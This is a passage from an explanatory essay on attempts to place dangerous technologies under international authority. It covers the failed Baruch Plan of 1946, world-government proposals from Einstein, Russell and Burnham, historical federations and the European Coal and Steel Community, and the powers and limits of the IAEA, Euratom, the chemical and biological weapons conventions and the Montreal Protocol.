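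The Soviet delegate, Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing roughly the reverse order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July held by Papers Past, Gromyko defended this on grounds of sovereignty. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

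| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | At a late stage, with no date set | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Who punishes a violator? | Other nations, by means left open | The Security Council, with no veto | The violator's own government |
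| Who takes the first large risk? | The Soviet Union, by revealing its uranium | The Soviet Union, by revealing its uranium | The United States, by disarming before anyone can check on the others |

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a government chronology republished by ICAAD. (Some histories give the date as 31 December, when the commission's report was due at the Security Council.) The commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International control*, although token debate continued into 1948.

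### Why did it fail?

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, thought he could catch up, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Craig says Stalin would not have accepted the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme "in a million years".

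Looking back forty years later, Gromyko agreed, but he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin refused partly for that reason, he might have responded differently to a rival who had already stopped making bombs. Truman never made Stimson's offer, so we don't know whether he would have.

The American government was hardly more willing. Craig argues that it would have accepted international control only through a body it dominated. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and made up for the size of the Soviet army in Europe.

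They also expected to keep their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought Soviet industry too primitive to copy it and Soviet uranium too poor. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

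This confidence helps to explain why the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating. Let *L* be the harm to the United States of disarming and then facing a hidden Soviet bomb, and *R* the harm of an open arms race. With a 1 per cent chance of cheating, the agreement is better if 0.01*L* is less than *R*, that is, if being cheated is less than a hundred times as bad as an arms race. This condition is easy to meet if the arms race is dangerous, but much harder to meet in the eyes of officials who expect to win the race comfortably and therefore think *R* is small.

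The Chiefs' better argument was that nobody was offering them 99 per cent. A paper prepared for them, published by the US Department of State, advised that no realistic system of inspection was "as yet apparent". If the true figure had been 70 per cent, the agreement would have made sense only if being cheated was less than about three times as bad as an arms race.

Craig partly blames espionage. In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that the Soviet Union had been stealing atomic secrets, and Craig thinks this helped persuade Truman that international control was too risky. But he dates the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which recommended international control, to January, before the news broke. The consultants finished it in March, several weeks after the scandal, and the State Department still published it. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. It must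 have made an agreement harder to sell to the public, but it did not stop officials from proposing one.

The plans were badly designed, which caused some of the trouble. Any timetable leaves one side exposed first, and each government proposed one that exposed the other. Smaller, simultaneous steps might have been easier to accept. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day surveyors started work in both countries.

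The quarrel over the veto was also partly avoidable. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that abolishing the veto would have gained the United States little, because the only real penalty for a great power was the threat of war, which the veto could not have prevented. Craig explains that abolishing it still mattered to Stalin because he knew that Washington knew he had started a bomb project. By signing, he would have given the Security Council permission to act against him.

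Mistrust did more damage, and a better timetable could not have removed it. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected the United States to dominate any controlling body. He had good reason, since it had most of the experts and a friendly majority at the United Nations. Inspection was also a problem, because a survey of Soviet plants thorough enough to reassure Washington would have identified targets for American bombers, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive attack.

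Even perfect trust would not have been enough if each government preferred being the only one with the bomb to nobody having it. The evidence suggests that many American officials had this preference, and perhaps Stalin did too. Overcoming it would have required enforcement, and the Authority had no force of its own. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that clearer thinking in Washington would probably not have saved it. They suggest that it would have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if the two powers had been equally strong or the Soviet Union had been content to be the junior partner.

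They also draw the more hopeful lesson that a frightening new technology, arriving just after a terrible war, could make international control official American policy within a year, when the idea would normally have seemed naive. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team, for example, backed international control only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States, and gave it up when the Soviet Union rejected those terms.

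### World government by consent

World federalists thought the Authority was too modest. In his bestseller *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), Emery Reves argued that wars happen wherever sovereign groups live side by side with no law above them, and end when those groups hand their sovereignty to something larger. On this view, even an agency that owned every uranium mine would not remove the cause of war.

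In November 1945 Albert Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. He said he feared the tyranny of such a government, but feared another war more. By 1947 he was prepared to begin without the Soviet Union as long as it could join later. Four prominent Soviet scientists replied in an open letter that a world government would serve American capitalism. Their government had made much the same objection to the international atomic authority that Bernard Baruch proposed in 1946. The idea had considerable support in the United States, where about a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution in 1949 that would have made world federation a basic aim of foreign policy.

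The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the best-known reply to the world federalists in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). They compared the world to the thirteen American states of 1787, but Niebuhr answered that those states already shared a language and a culture and had fought a war of independence together, so their constitution perfected a union that already existed. He argued that a government can't create a community by decree, because its police can handle a few lawbreakers but not a population that feels no loyalty to it. He also argued that fear of mutual destruction would not create that loyalty, because many peoples had united against a common enemy but he knew of none that had united out of fear of each other.

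Niebuhr was right about the great powers of 1949, which could not agree on who should inspect mines, but his argument is too strong as a general rule. France's government, for example, did much to turn its subjects into Frenchmen through schools and military service, long after it began ruling them. But French kings had gained many of their provinces by war or inheritance, without asking the inhabitants. Such cases suggest that government can come before community, though they offer little help to anyone who wants government to begin by consent.

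### World government by threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a world government as much as Einstein did, but doubted that states would ever agree to one. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan*, traces his reasoning to Hobbes. Russell wrote in 1945 that every valid argument Hobbes gave for government was also an argument for international government. He had already said in 1938 that it would probably begin as the despotism of a single nation. He thought this would soften with time, because fear of war is what keeps despots in power. (Caplan draws the opposite conclusion, that a tyranny with no foreign rivals would last longer.)

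For a few years the American monopoly seemed to offer a way to do it. Russell's statements varied, partly according to his audience.

- In a private letter of 1 September 1945, he wrote that only one thing could save the world, which was for America to make war on Russia within two years and set up a world empire. He called this something "I should not dream of advocating".

- In an article later that month, he wrote that the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament almost everywhere else. If this took one or two wars, they would be short. He considered it less desirable than agreement but better than the destruction of civilisation, and feared that Washington had too much respect for international justice to try it.

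- In a speech of December 1947, he proposed an alliance that would invite the Soviet Union to join on its terms and threaten war if it refused. He thought Moscow would probably give in.

Russell therefore mostly recommended a threat, hoping that war would not follow. According to Lippincott, he came to think that if the threat failed, the war might kill 500 million people and set European civilisation back five centuries, and that it would still be worth fighting. If there had been even a one-in-ten chance that Stalin would refuse, the expected death toll from making the threat would have been 50 million.

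Russell later denied having advocated preventive war. He was franker in a BBC interview in March 1959, saying that he had expected the Russians to yield but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Lippincott finds some truth in this but does not think Russell's disclaimers fully account for what he had said. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener who remembered Russell openly calling, in a speech, for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb. This is a recollection rather than a transcript, but it is fairly close to the article of September 1945.

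In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), the American political theorist and former Trotskyist James Burnham argued that a single power had to control atomic weapons. He thought world government by consent was unattainable, which left a choice between a Soviet and an American empire. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he recommended subverting the Soviet state and, if this failed, bombing its military targets.

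The United States probably could not have forced the Soviet Union to submit. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Its planners did not know where many of the targets were. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept 175 divisions and could probably have overrun much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or more on the Allied side. No state in the nuclear age has had a better chance to take the Hobbesian route by conquest, but American leaders lacked the means and the public support to do it.

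The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, on which Russell's case for coercion depended. He gradually turned to nuclear disarmament, the cause most people now remember him for.

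## Have independent states ever merged their power because of technology?

The strongest states would not give up control of atomic weapons in the 1940s, but weaker states have sometimes given up much more. Thirteen American states formed a federation in 1787–89, the Swiss cantons did so in 1848, and six west European countries agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Technology played some part in each case, but only the six governments in 1951 cited a technology's danger as a reason for pooling sovereignty. None of these unions involved a great power letting its equals outvote it.

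### Three federations

The American states were sovereign under the Articles of Confederation of 1781. Their Congress could ask them for money and soldiers, but it could not tax and often received less than it asked for. Under the Constitution, the states gave a federal government the power to tax, raise an army, regulate trade and make laws that applied directly to citizens.

Supporters of the Constitution cited several dangers. British troops still held forts on American soil, Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American ships, and a rising of indebted farmers in Massachusetts had frightened property owners. In the *Federalist* essays of 1787–88, John Jay warned that foreign powers would take advantage of a divided America, and Alexander Hamilton argued that separate states would end up fighting each other. None of these dangers came from a new technology, so technology was not the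 reason for the union, though it helped to make it practical. James Madison argued in the essays that better roads and canals would make such a large republic easier to govern.

Not all the states joined freely. Rhode Island ratified the Constitution only in May 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

The Swiss union involved more force. In 1845 seven Catholic cantons formed a separate alliance within the loose Swiss league. The other cantons defeated them in November 1847, in a war that lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. The constitution of 1848 gave a federal government control of foreign policy, customs, coinage and the post. Most cantons approved it and then applied it to the rest.

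The Swiss feared another civil war and intervention by neighbouring monarchies, especially Austria. Merchants also wanted to abolish hundreds of internal tolls. The first railway wholly inside Switzerland had opened in 1847, and trains made tolls between cantons more of a nuisance, but this was only part of the background.

Prussia created the German Empire of 1871 largely by war. In 1866 it defeated Austria and most of the other German states, annexed several of them and organised the rest of the north into a federation under its leadership. Bavaria and the other southern states joined during the war against France in 1870–71. The smaller states gave up their foreign policies and most of their military independence. Technology was a means of conquest here, as railways carried Prussian troops to the front quickly and, in 1866, their breech-loading rifles fired much faster than the Austrians'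 muzzle-loaders.

Prussia, the only great power in this union, gave up very little. It had 17 of the 58 votes in the council of member governments, and 14 votes could block any change to the constitution.

### Pooling the industries of war

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best candidate for a union caused by technology. Its six members were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed it on 9 May 1950 (*Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Armies needed steel for guns, tanks and shells, and steelmakers needed coal. Schuman said pooling the two industries would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

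The six governments signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), which the research centre CVCE has published, the following April. It created a High Authority of nine people, no more than two from any country, who had to act independently of their governments. They decided by majority vote, and their decisions were binding. They could:

- tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of its value, or more if two-thirds of the governments agreed;

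- demand information from companies and send officials to check it, with the same rights as national tax inspectors;

- stop a company from using outside money for an investment that depended on illegal subsidies;

- forbid mergers and price-fixing agreements;

- limit production in a slump, if a council of ministers from the member states agreed;

- fine companies that disobeyed, with national authorities obliged to collect the money.

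When the High Authority needed the ministers' consent, it usually had to win over four of the six governments. At least one of the four had to be France or West Germany, the only members that each produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel. The other members could therefore outvote either country alone, but not both together.

The High Authority had much less power over governments than over companies. If a government broke the rules, the High Authority could give it a deadline to comply, and the government could appeal to the Community's court. If the government still did not comply, two-thirds of the ministers could agree to withhold money owed to it or let the other members restrict its trade. If that failed, the High Authority could only refer the matter back to the ministers.

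The High Authority sometimes overruled a large member. In 1953 the West German government complained that tax rules at the border gave French steel an unfair advantage. The High Authority consulted a committee led by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen and kept the existing rules. But in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up across the Community, the High Authority asked the ministers for emergency powers to limit production. France and West Germany were among those who refused, and the plan failed.

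These powers made secret rearmament harder, because the High Authority could see what companies were producing and planning to build. They did not make war materially impossible, because the treaty left the ownership of mines and steelworks unchanged, and a government set on war could have seized the plants on its own territory. On the six-level scale of authority, the Community reached the fourth level, binding majority decisions, in two industries. It did not reach the fifth because it neither owned nor ran the plants, whereas the proposed Atomic Development Authority would have done both.

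Steel was also no longer the decisive military technology. In a 2012 exchange of letters with Krotz, Maher and others on the causes of European integration, Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine note that France decided in December 1954 to build an atomic bomb. Its prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, saw the bomb as the main difference between France and Germany. France shared control of the industry that had armed Germany in two world wars, but wanted the newer and more dangerous technology for itself.

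### German defeat and American protection

West Germany had little independence to surrender because it was still under Allied supervision. An international authority already controlled the output of the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, and Schuman's proposal promised to respect that authority's powers. According to CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration*, the plan's main designer, Jean Monnet, explained it to the Allied High Commission for Germany two weeks after Schuman announced it. By joining, West Germany exchanged controls imposed by the victors for controls it would share as an equal. France gave up more, since it had been free to run its own industries.

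The United States also limited France's alternatives. To help contain communism, it wanted German industry to recover. Norrin Ripsman, another contributor to the 2012 exchange, argues that Monnet and Schuman feared this recovery would eventually let Germany threaten France again, so they looked for a way to tie German industry into a larger European body.

American troops made the risk of German rearmament easier for France to accept. Ripsman reports that by 1948 French military leaders considered rearmament essential for defence against the Soviet Union. French politicians put it off until the autumn of 1954, when they had a firm American commitment to keep troops in Europe. If Germany had attacked, France could have called on a much stronger ally. A union of the whole world would have no such outside protector.

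### The army France rejected

The same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. It would have merged much of their armed forces into a European army, so that West Germany could contribute soldiers without having its own army. The French National Assembly rejected the treaty on 30 August 1954, by 319 votes to 264.

France feared Germany as well as the Soviet Union. According to Sheetz and Haine, a poll in October 1950 found 51 per cent of French people against including German units in a European army and 21 per cent in favour. They argue that a successful European army might also have encouraged the Americans to leave, since President Eisenhower thought his troops could go home within four to eight years. France would then have faced the Soviet Union beside a rearmed Germany. NATO, the American-led alliance, offered more protection and let France keep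 its own army.

| Union | What members gave up | Danger they cited | Role of technology | Were members great powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1787–89 | Foreign policy, control of trade and exclusive power to tax their citizens | Britain, Spain, disorder and war between states | Background: better transport made a large republic practical | No |
| Switzerland, 1848 | Foreign policy, customs, coinage and post | Civil war and foreign intervention | Background: railways made internal tolls more of a nuisance | No |
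| Germany, 1871 | Foreign policy and most military independence, except for Prussia | France and, for some smaller states, Prussia | Means of conquest: railways and rifles | Only Prussia |
| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | Some control over two industries | Another war with Germany, and the Soviet Union | A stated reason: the two industries supplied armies | No, though France and Germany had been |
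| Defence Community, rejected 1954 | Much of their armed forces, if it had taken effect | The Soviet Union and a separate German army | Background: modern weapons made the Soviet threat greater | No |

Only the Coal and Steel Community comes close to passing all three tests from the opening section. It could bind a member that disagreed, and Schuman cited the military use of coal and steel as a reason for creating it. But West Germany was not fully independent, and the technology was decades old. By 1950 the danger of steel had not changed, but Germany was recovering.

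Britain's behaviour fits the last column. David McCourt and Andrew Glencross, who also took part in the 2012 exchange, quote its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, denying in 1947 that Britain had "ceased to be a great power". Britain stayed out of the European Communities in the 1950s. They think its leaders changed their minds after the Suez crisis of 1956 showed how much they depended on the United States. Britain joined in 1973.

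### Do states unite only against an enemy?

The American political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that federations begin as bargains between politicians with military motives. Those who offer the bargain want to expand their territory without conquest, usually to meet a foreign threat or prepare for their own aggression. Those who accept it want protection or a share of the gains. Riker considered these motives necessary, so a single federation formed without them would refute his theory.

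*Alliances Versus Federations* (1994) objects that Riker does not explain why some threatened states federate while others only form an alliance. In 1954, for example, the west Europeans faced a very powerful Soviet army and chose an alliance.

Foreign threats are also so common that one can be found before almost any event. If four-fifths of states face a serious foreign threat at any given time, and threats have no effect on union, five unrelated unions would still all follow a threat about 33 per cent of the time. The theory is even harder to refute if weak threats count. Riker explained the Nigerian federation of 1954 partly by the ambitions of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, which does not border Nigeria and was still a British colony.

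In *Uniting States*, Parent (2011) narrows the claim to voluntary unions, which he calls balancing coalitions of last resort. According to the summary in Schwartz (2019), *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, Parent claims to have examined every relevant case and finds that the outside threat has to be "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". These conditions help with the question Riker left open. A weak threat would not justify giving up independence, and even a union might be useless against an overwhelming one. If the threat will soon pass, a temporary alliance is enough. If it falls mainly on one state, the others can leave that state to deal with it.

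Schwartz argues that Parent biased his results by leaving out valid cases. His example is the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958. He finds that domestic threats and leaders' personal ambitions could also cause a union. This is a good objection to the claim that only a shared outside threat can cause one. But Syria left after three years, so the case may still support the weaker claim that such unions rarely last without an outside threat.

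Evidence from China suggests that outside attack can encourage political unity over a much longer period. In *Unified China; Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability that China was politically unified by 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points. At China's average of 2.5 attacks per decade, that would add up to 16 to 21 points. But Chinese dynasties usually unified the country by conquest, so this is weak evidence about whether threatened states will unite by agreement.

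### Was the Soviet Union the real founder of Europe?

In *Europe United*, Rosato (2011) applies a similar argument to western Europe. No country there could match the Soviet Union alone, and all feared that the Americans would go home. An ordinary alliance would have kept their economies separate, without the economies of scale and technical progress that the Soviet Union gained from its size. They therefore needed a single economy under a central authority. France and West Germany were about equally strong, so neither could run it alone, and they agreed to share control.

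On this account, technology made size more valuable because modern armies depended on large industrial economies, but the pressure to unite came from the Soviet Union.

Rosato has trouble explaining why Britain stayed out. In the 2012 exchange, he replies that Britain could leave the work to the Six, whose combined economic power roughly equalled that of the Soviet Union in the 1950s. But when Ripsman argues that the Soviet threat later declined, Rosato answers that the Soviet Union had about twice the military and economic power of the Six throughout the Cold War. These figures seem incompatible for the 1950s. His theory requires the Six to be strong enough to do without Britain but too weak to rely on an ordinary alliance.

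Rosato also argues that if France had mainly feared Germany, it could have demanded a harsh peace or international control of the Ruhr. Ripsman's point about American policy weakens this argument, since France could hardly hold back German industry while the United States wanted to rebuild it.

Moravcsik (2013), in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*, accuses Rosato of selecting and misreading evidence to suit his theory. For example, Rosato suggests that governments integrated their economies first because they could set up a joint army quickly if the Americans left, but would need longer to build a joint economy. Moravcsik calls this idea intriguing but finds that the book cites no leader or official document to support it.

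Moravcsik gives most weight to economic interests, such as larger markets for farmers and manufacturers. In earlier work, he compared economic and geopolitical explanations for 15 cases in which a national government negotiated over integration. He found that geopolitics and related ideas had an important effect in seven, and fundamentally changed the outcome in three. The political scientist Craig Parsons thinks ideas did more to produce the treaties, because some leaders were committed to a united Europe. In his view, economic interests then made the results hard to undo.

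The economic account fits the later common market better than the Coal and Steel Community. Schuman wanted modern industries and higher living standards, but these goals alone do not explain why he began with two industries that supplied armies, or why he focused so much on France and Germany. Fear of Germany probably explains the choice of industries, and the Soviet threat explains why the United States wanted a strong West Germany and was willing to protect its neighbours.

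### What happens when the enemy has gone?

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 tested Rosato's theory. Rosato (2011), in *Europe's Troubles*, argued that the collapse had removed the strategic reason for integration, and predicted "worse times ahead" unless the balance of power changed. Yet the members agreed in December 1991 to create a common currency, and 21 countries now use the euro. They gave up control of their interest rates and exchange rates, more than the founders had pooled in 1951. Rosato replies that the plans dated from the Cold War and that prosperity hid the strain in the 1990s. But no country has abandoned the euro, even during the debt crisis that began around the time he was writing.

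This suggests that a union may need an enemy to begin but not to continue. Ripsman's figures on French opinion support this. In 1956 almost three-quarters of French people surveyed had a negative opinion of West Germany. By 1964, 58 per cent had a positive opinion and 11 per cent a negative one. In 1989, 80 per cent supported German unification within European institutions. Common institutions came before goodwill in this case, although Reinhold Niebuhr had argued that a government cannot create a community by decree. Prosperity and time probably helped too.

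The American union, by contrast, grew weaker after 1815. No foreign power seriously threatened to conquer it, and the states increasingly quarrelled over slavery. Eleven of them left in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government brought them back in a war that killed at least 620,000 people, about 2 per cent of the population. The same share of today's world population would be roughly 165 million. The fading of foreign threats made leaving less dangerous, though it did not cause the quarrel.

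Britain left the European Union peacefully on 31 January 2020. Its voters had chosen to leave by 52 to 48 per cent in 2016, and by then the treaties included a procedure for withdrawal. The treaty of 1951 had none, though it was due to expire after fifty years. Leaving was easier because Britain had kept its own army, currency and nuclear weapons. If a common authority had controlled the missiles, the two sides would also have had to agree on who should keep them, and much more would have been at stake than in the talks on trade.

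### Could a shared danger take the enemy's place?

A union of the whole world could not have a foreign enemy. If unions form only to balance against outsiders, the process should stop when two large blocs are left, since there would be no outsider for them to unite against. Past unions could then lead to a more dangerous rivalry instead of a world authority.

An enemy helps states to unite because it punishes them for failing to. In the first game of the opening section, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose that any cheating also breaks up a defensive union and exposes both members to an enemy, which costs each of them *E*. A state that cheats alone then gets 4 − *E*, so if *E* is greater than 1, it does better to keep the agreement when its partner does. The enemy therefore turns an enforcement problem into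 an assurance problem. Each state should keep the agreement if it thinks the chance that its partner will do so is above 1/*E*, which is one half if *E* is 2 and one tenth if *E* is 10.

A dangerous technology could have the same effect. Suppose that secretly developing it has a probability *q* of causing an accident in which every state loses *D*. The expected loss, *qD*, then replaces *E* in the calculation. A 1 per cent chance of an accident in which every state loses 200 would deter cheating as much as an enemy that inflicts a loss of 2.

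This works only if governments believe their own programmes endanger them. With nuclear weapons, they mostly fear other countries' programmes. That may partly explain why, as Craig points out, more than seventy years of nuclear danger have produced no powerful supranational body for arms control. He adds that international institutions constrain the nuclear powers no more than they did sixty years ago.

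A danger that nobody controls may not unite states either. Jebari and Adler note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment and tests, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Even an asteroid heading for Earth might not unite them. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without international institutions to build trust, a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction, because anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

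Technological danger meets only some of Parent's conditions. It can be severe, and it will last indefinitely, because people can't easily forget how to make a weapon. But states often don't share it equally. A state that leads in a technology may think it has more to gain than to fear from it, while a state that is behind has good reason to want common control.

Countries' fear of one another can still contribute to a union. Niebuhr wrote in 1949 that he knew of no peoples who had united out of mutual fear, and two years later France and West Germany came close to doing so. But they also had a Soviet enemy and an American protector, so their case doesn't show that mutual fear alone would have been enough.

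A shared danger also gives states less reason to merge than an enemy does. The west Europeans could hope that a combined economy would support a stronger defence against the Soviet Union, but combining two countries' laboratories would not in itself protect anyone from an engineered virus. That protection requires each country to follow strict safety rules and let inspectors from other countries check that it does, which does not necessarily require a common government.

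## How much authority have international bodies gained over dangerous technologies?

International bodies can inspect or even overrule states that remain separate. They now have real authority over weaker states, and over technologies that the strongest states can do without. But no great power has ever put a weapon it considered decisive under an authority that could overrule it.

### River boats and telegrams

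The first international bodies dealt with useful technologies, not dangerous ones. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna set up a commission for shipping on the Rhine. It still exists, and someone who loses a Rhine shipping case in a national court can appeal to it instead of to a national appeal court.

Twenty governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865. Until then, clerks at many borders had to write out each telegram and hand it to clerks on the other side. The Union gave its members common rules, which they mostly followed because everyone wanted messages to get through. But its treaty let any government stop telegrams it thought dangerous to the state, or suspend the service altogether. Nothing in the rules kept Britain from cutting Germany's undersea cables within hours of declaring war in August 1914.

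### Nuclear inspectors and the five exempt states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, about ten years after the Baruch Plan failed. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

Most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967. These five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and have chosen to let inspectors into some civilian plants. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all its nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

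The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot enter a nuclear plant by force. If a country breaks the rules, the Agency's board of 35 governments can vote to report it to the UN Security Council.

Iran has tested this limit most severely. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

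Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since then. As Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026), the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The Agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the Agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

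The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say nothing technical prevents inspectors from visiting. Iran answers that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), a report by its state broadcaster, Press TV. American and Israeli forces hit its nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has an obvious motive for hiding its uranium, but inspectors' findings could also help an attacker choose targets, as Soviet officials had reason to fear in 1946. The International Atomic Energy Agency can neither compel Iran to open its sites nor protect them if it does. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be working, but it also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium.

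### Who owns Europe's plutonium?

The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community went much further on paper in 1957, when they founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. Under Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), special fissile material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, is "the property of the Community". This resembles the ownership planned for the Atomic Development Authority in 1946, but Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards and other rules, and producers usually keep it on their own premises.

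Euratom's control over trade in fissile material matters more than its ownership of the material. Its supply agency has first refusal on ores and fissile material produced in member states, and only the agency may sign contracts to supply them. The European Commission, which is independent of the member governments, can veto the agency's decisions. France tried to bypass the agency, arguing that these rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971.

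France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960, two years after the Euratom treaty took effect. The treaty allowed this because it keeps inspectors away from material that a member is processing for defence. It does require the European Commission's assent for particularly dangerous experiments that might affect other members. When France resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995, the Commission decided the tests were not dangerous enough for this rule to apply.

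Britain's departure from Euratom showed how little the organisation's ownership of fissile material meant. Britain had about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, the largest such stock in the world. Under the withdrawal agreement, Euratom stopped owning the fissile material in Britain at the end of 2020, and nobody had to move any of it.

### Chemical weapons and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires every member, including the great powers, to declare its chemical weapons and destroy them in front of inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023. These stocks and smaller ones elsewhere came to more than 72,000 tonnes.

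The convention also allows challenge inspections, which are stronger than any inspection power the IAEA has. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, can stop the inspection. But once the inspectors arrive, the government may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. An American law of 1998 nevertheless lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

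No member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has ever asked for a challenge inspection. When Britain accused Russia in 2018 of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, it invited the OPCW to identify the chemical instead. One plausible reason is that a government could remove a few grams of poison before inspectors arrived, and a clean report would then help it deny the charge.

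In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. After it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Such votes can embarrass or exclude a government, but they cannot make it give up hidden weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. It bans germs and toxins in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes", as quoted in E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons*. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on why it is growing a microbe, which an outsider cannot see. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

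The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. When an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not investigate properly until the Soviet Union had collapsed. Governments later spent several years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put defence and business secrets at risk without catching cheats. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

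### Outvoting members on the ozone layer

The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Many were refrigerants or spray-can gases. Members can vote to tighten the limits on any chemical already on the protocol's list. They must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. No country has a veto, and the decision is "binding on all Parties", according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme.

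Under the original rule, set out in another UNEP text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users more weight. Members could still have overruled a great power if enough other large consumers voted against it.

Members have used the power to tighten limits many times. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the changes agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound every member. But members have settled such changes by consensus, so no great power has had to obey a limit it voted against. The possibility of losing a vote may still have made some more willing to compromise. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

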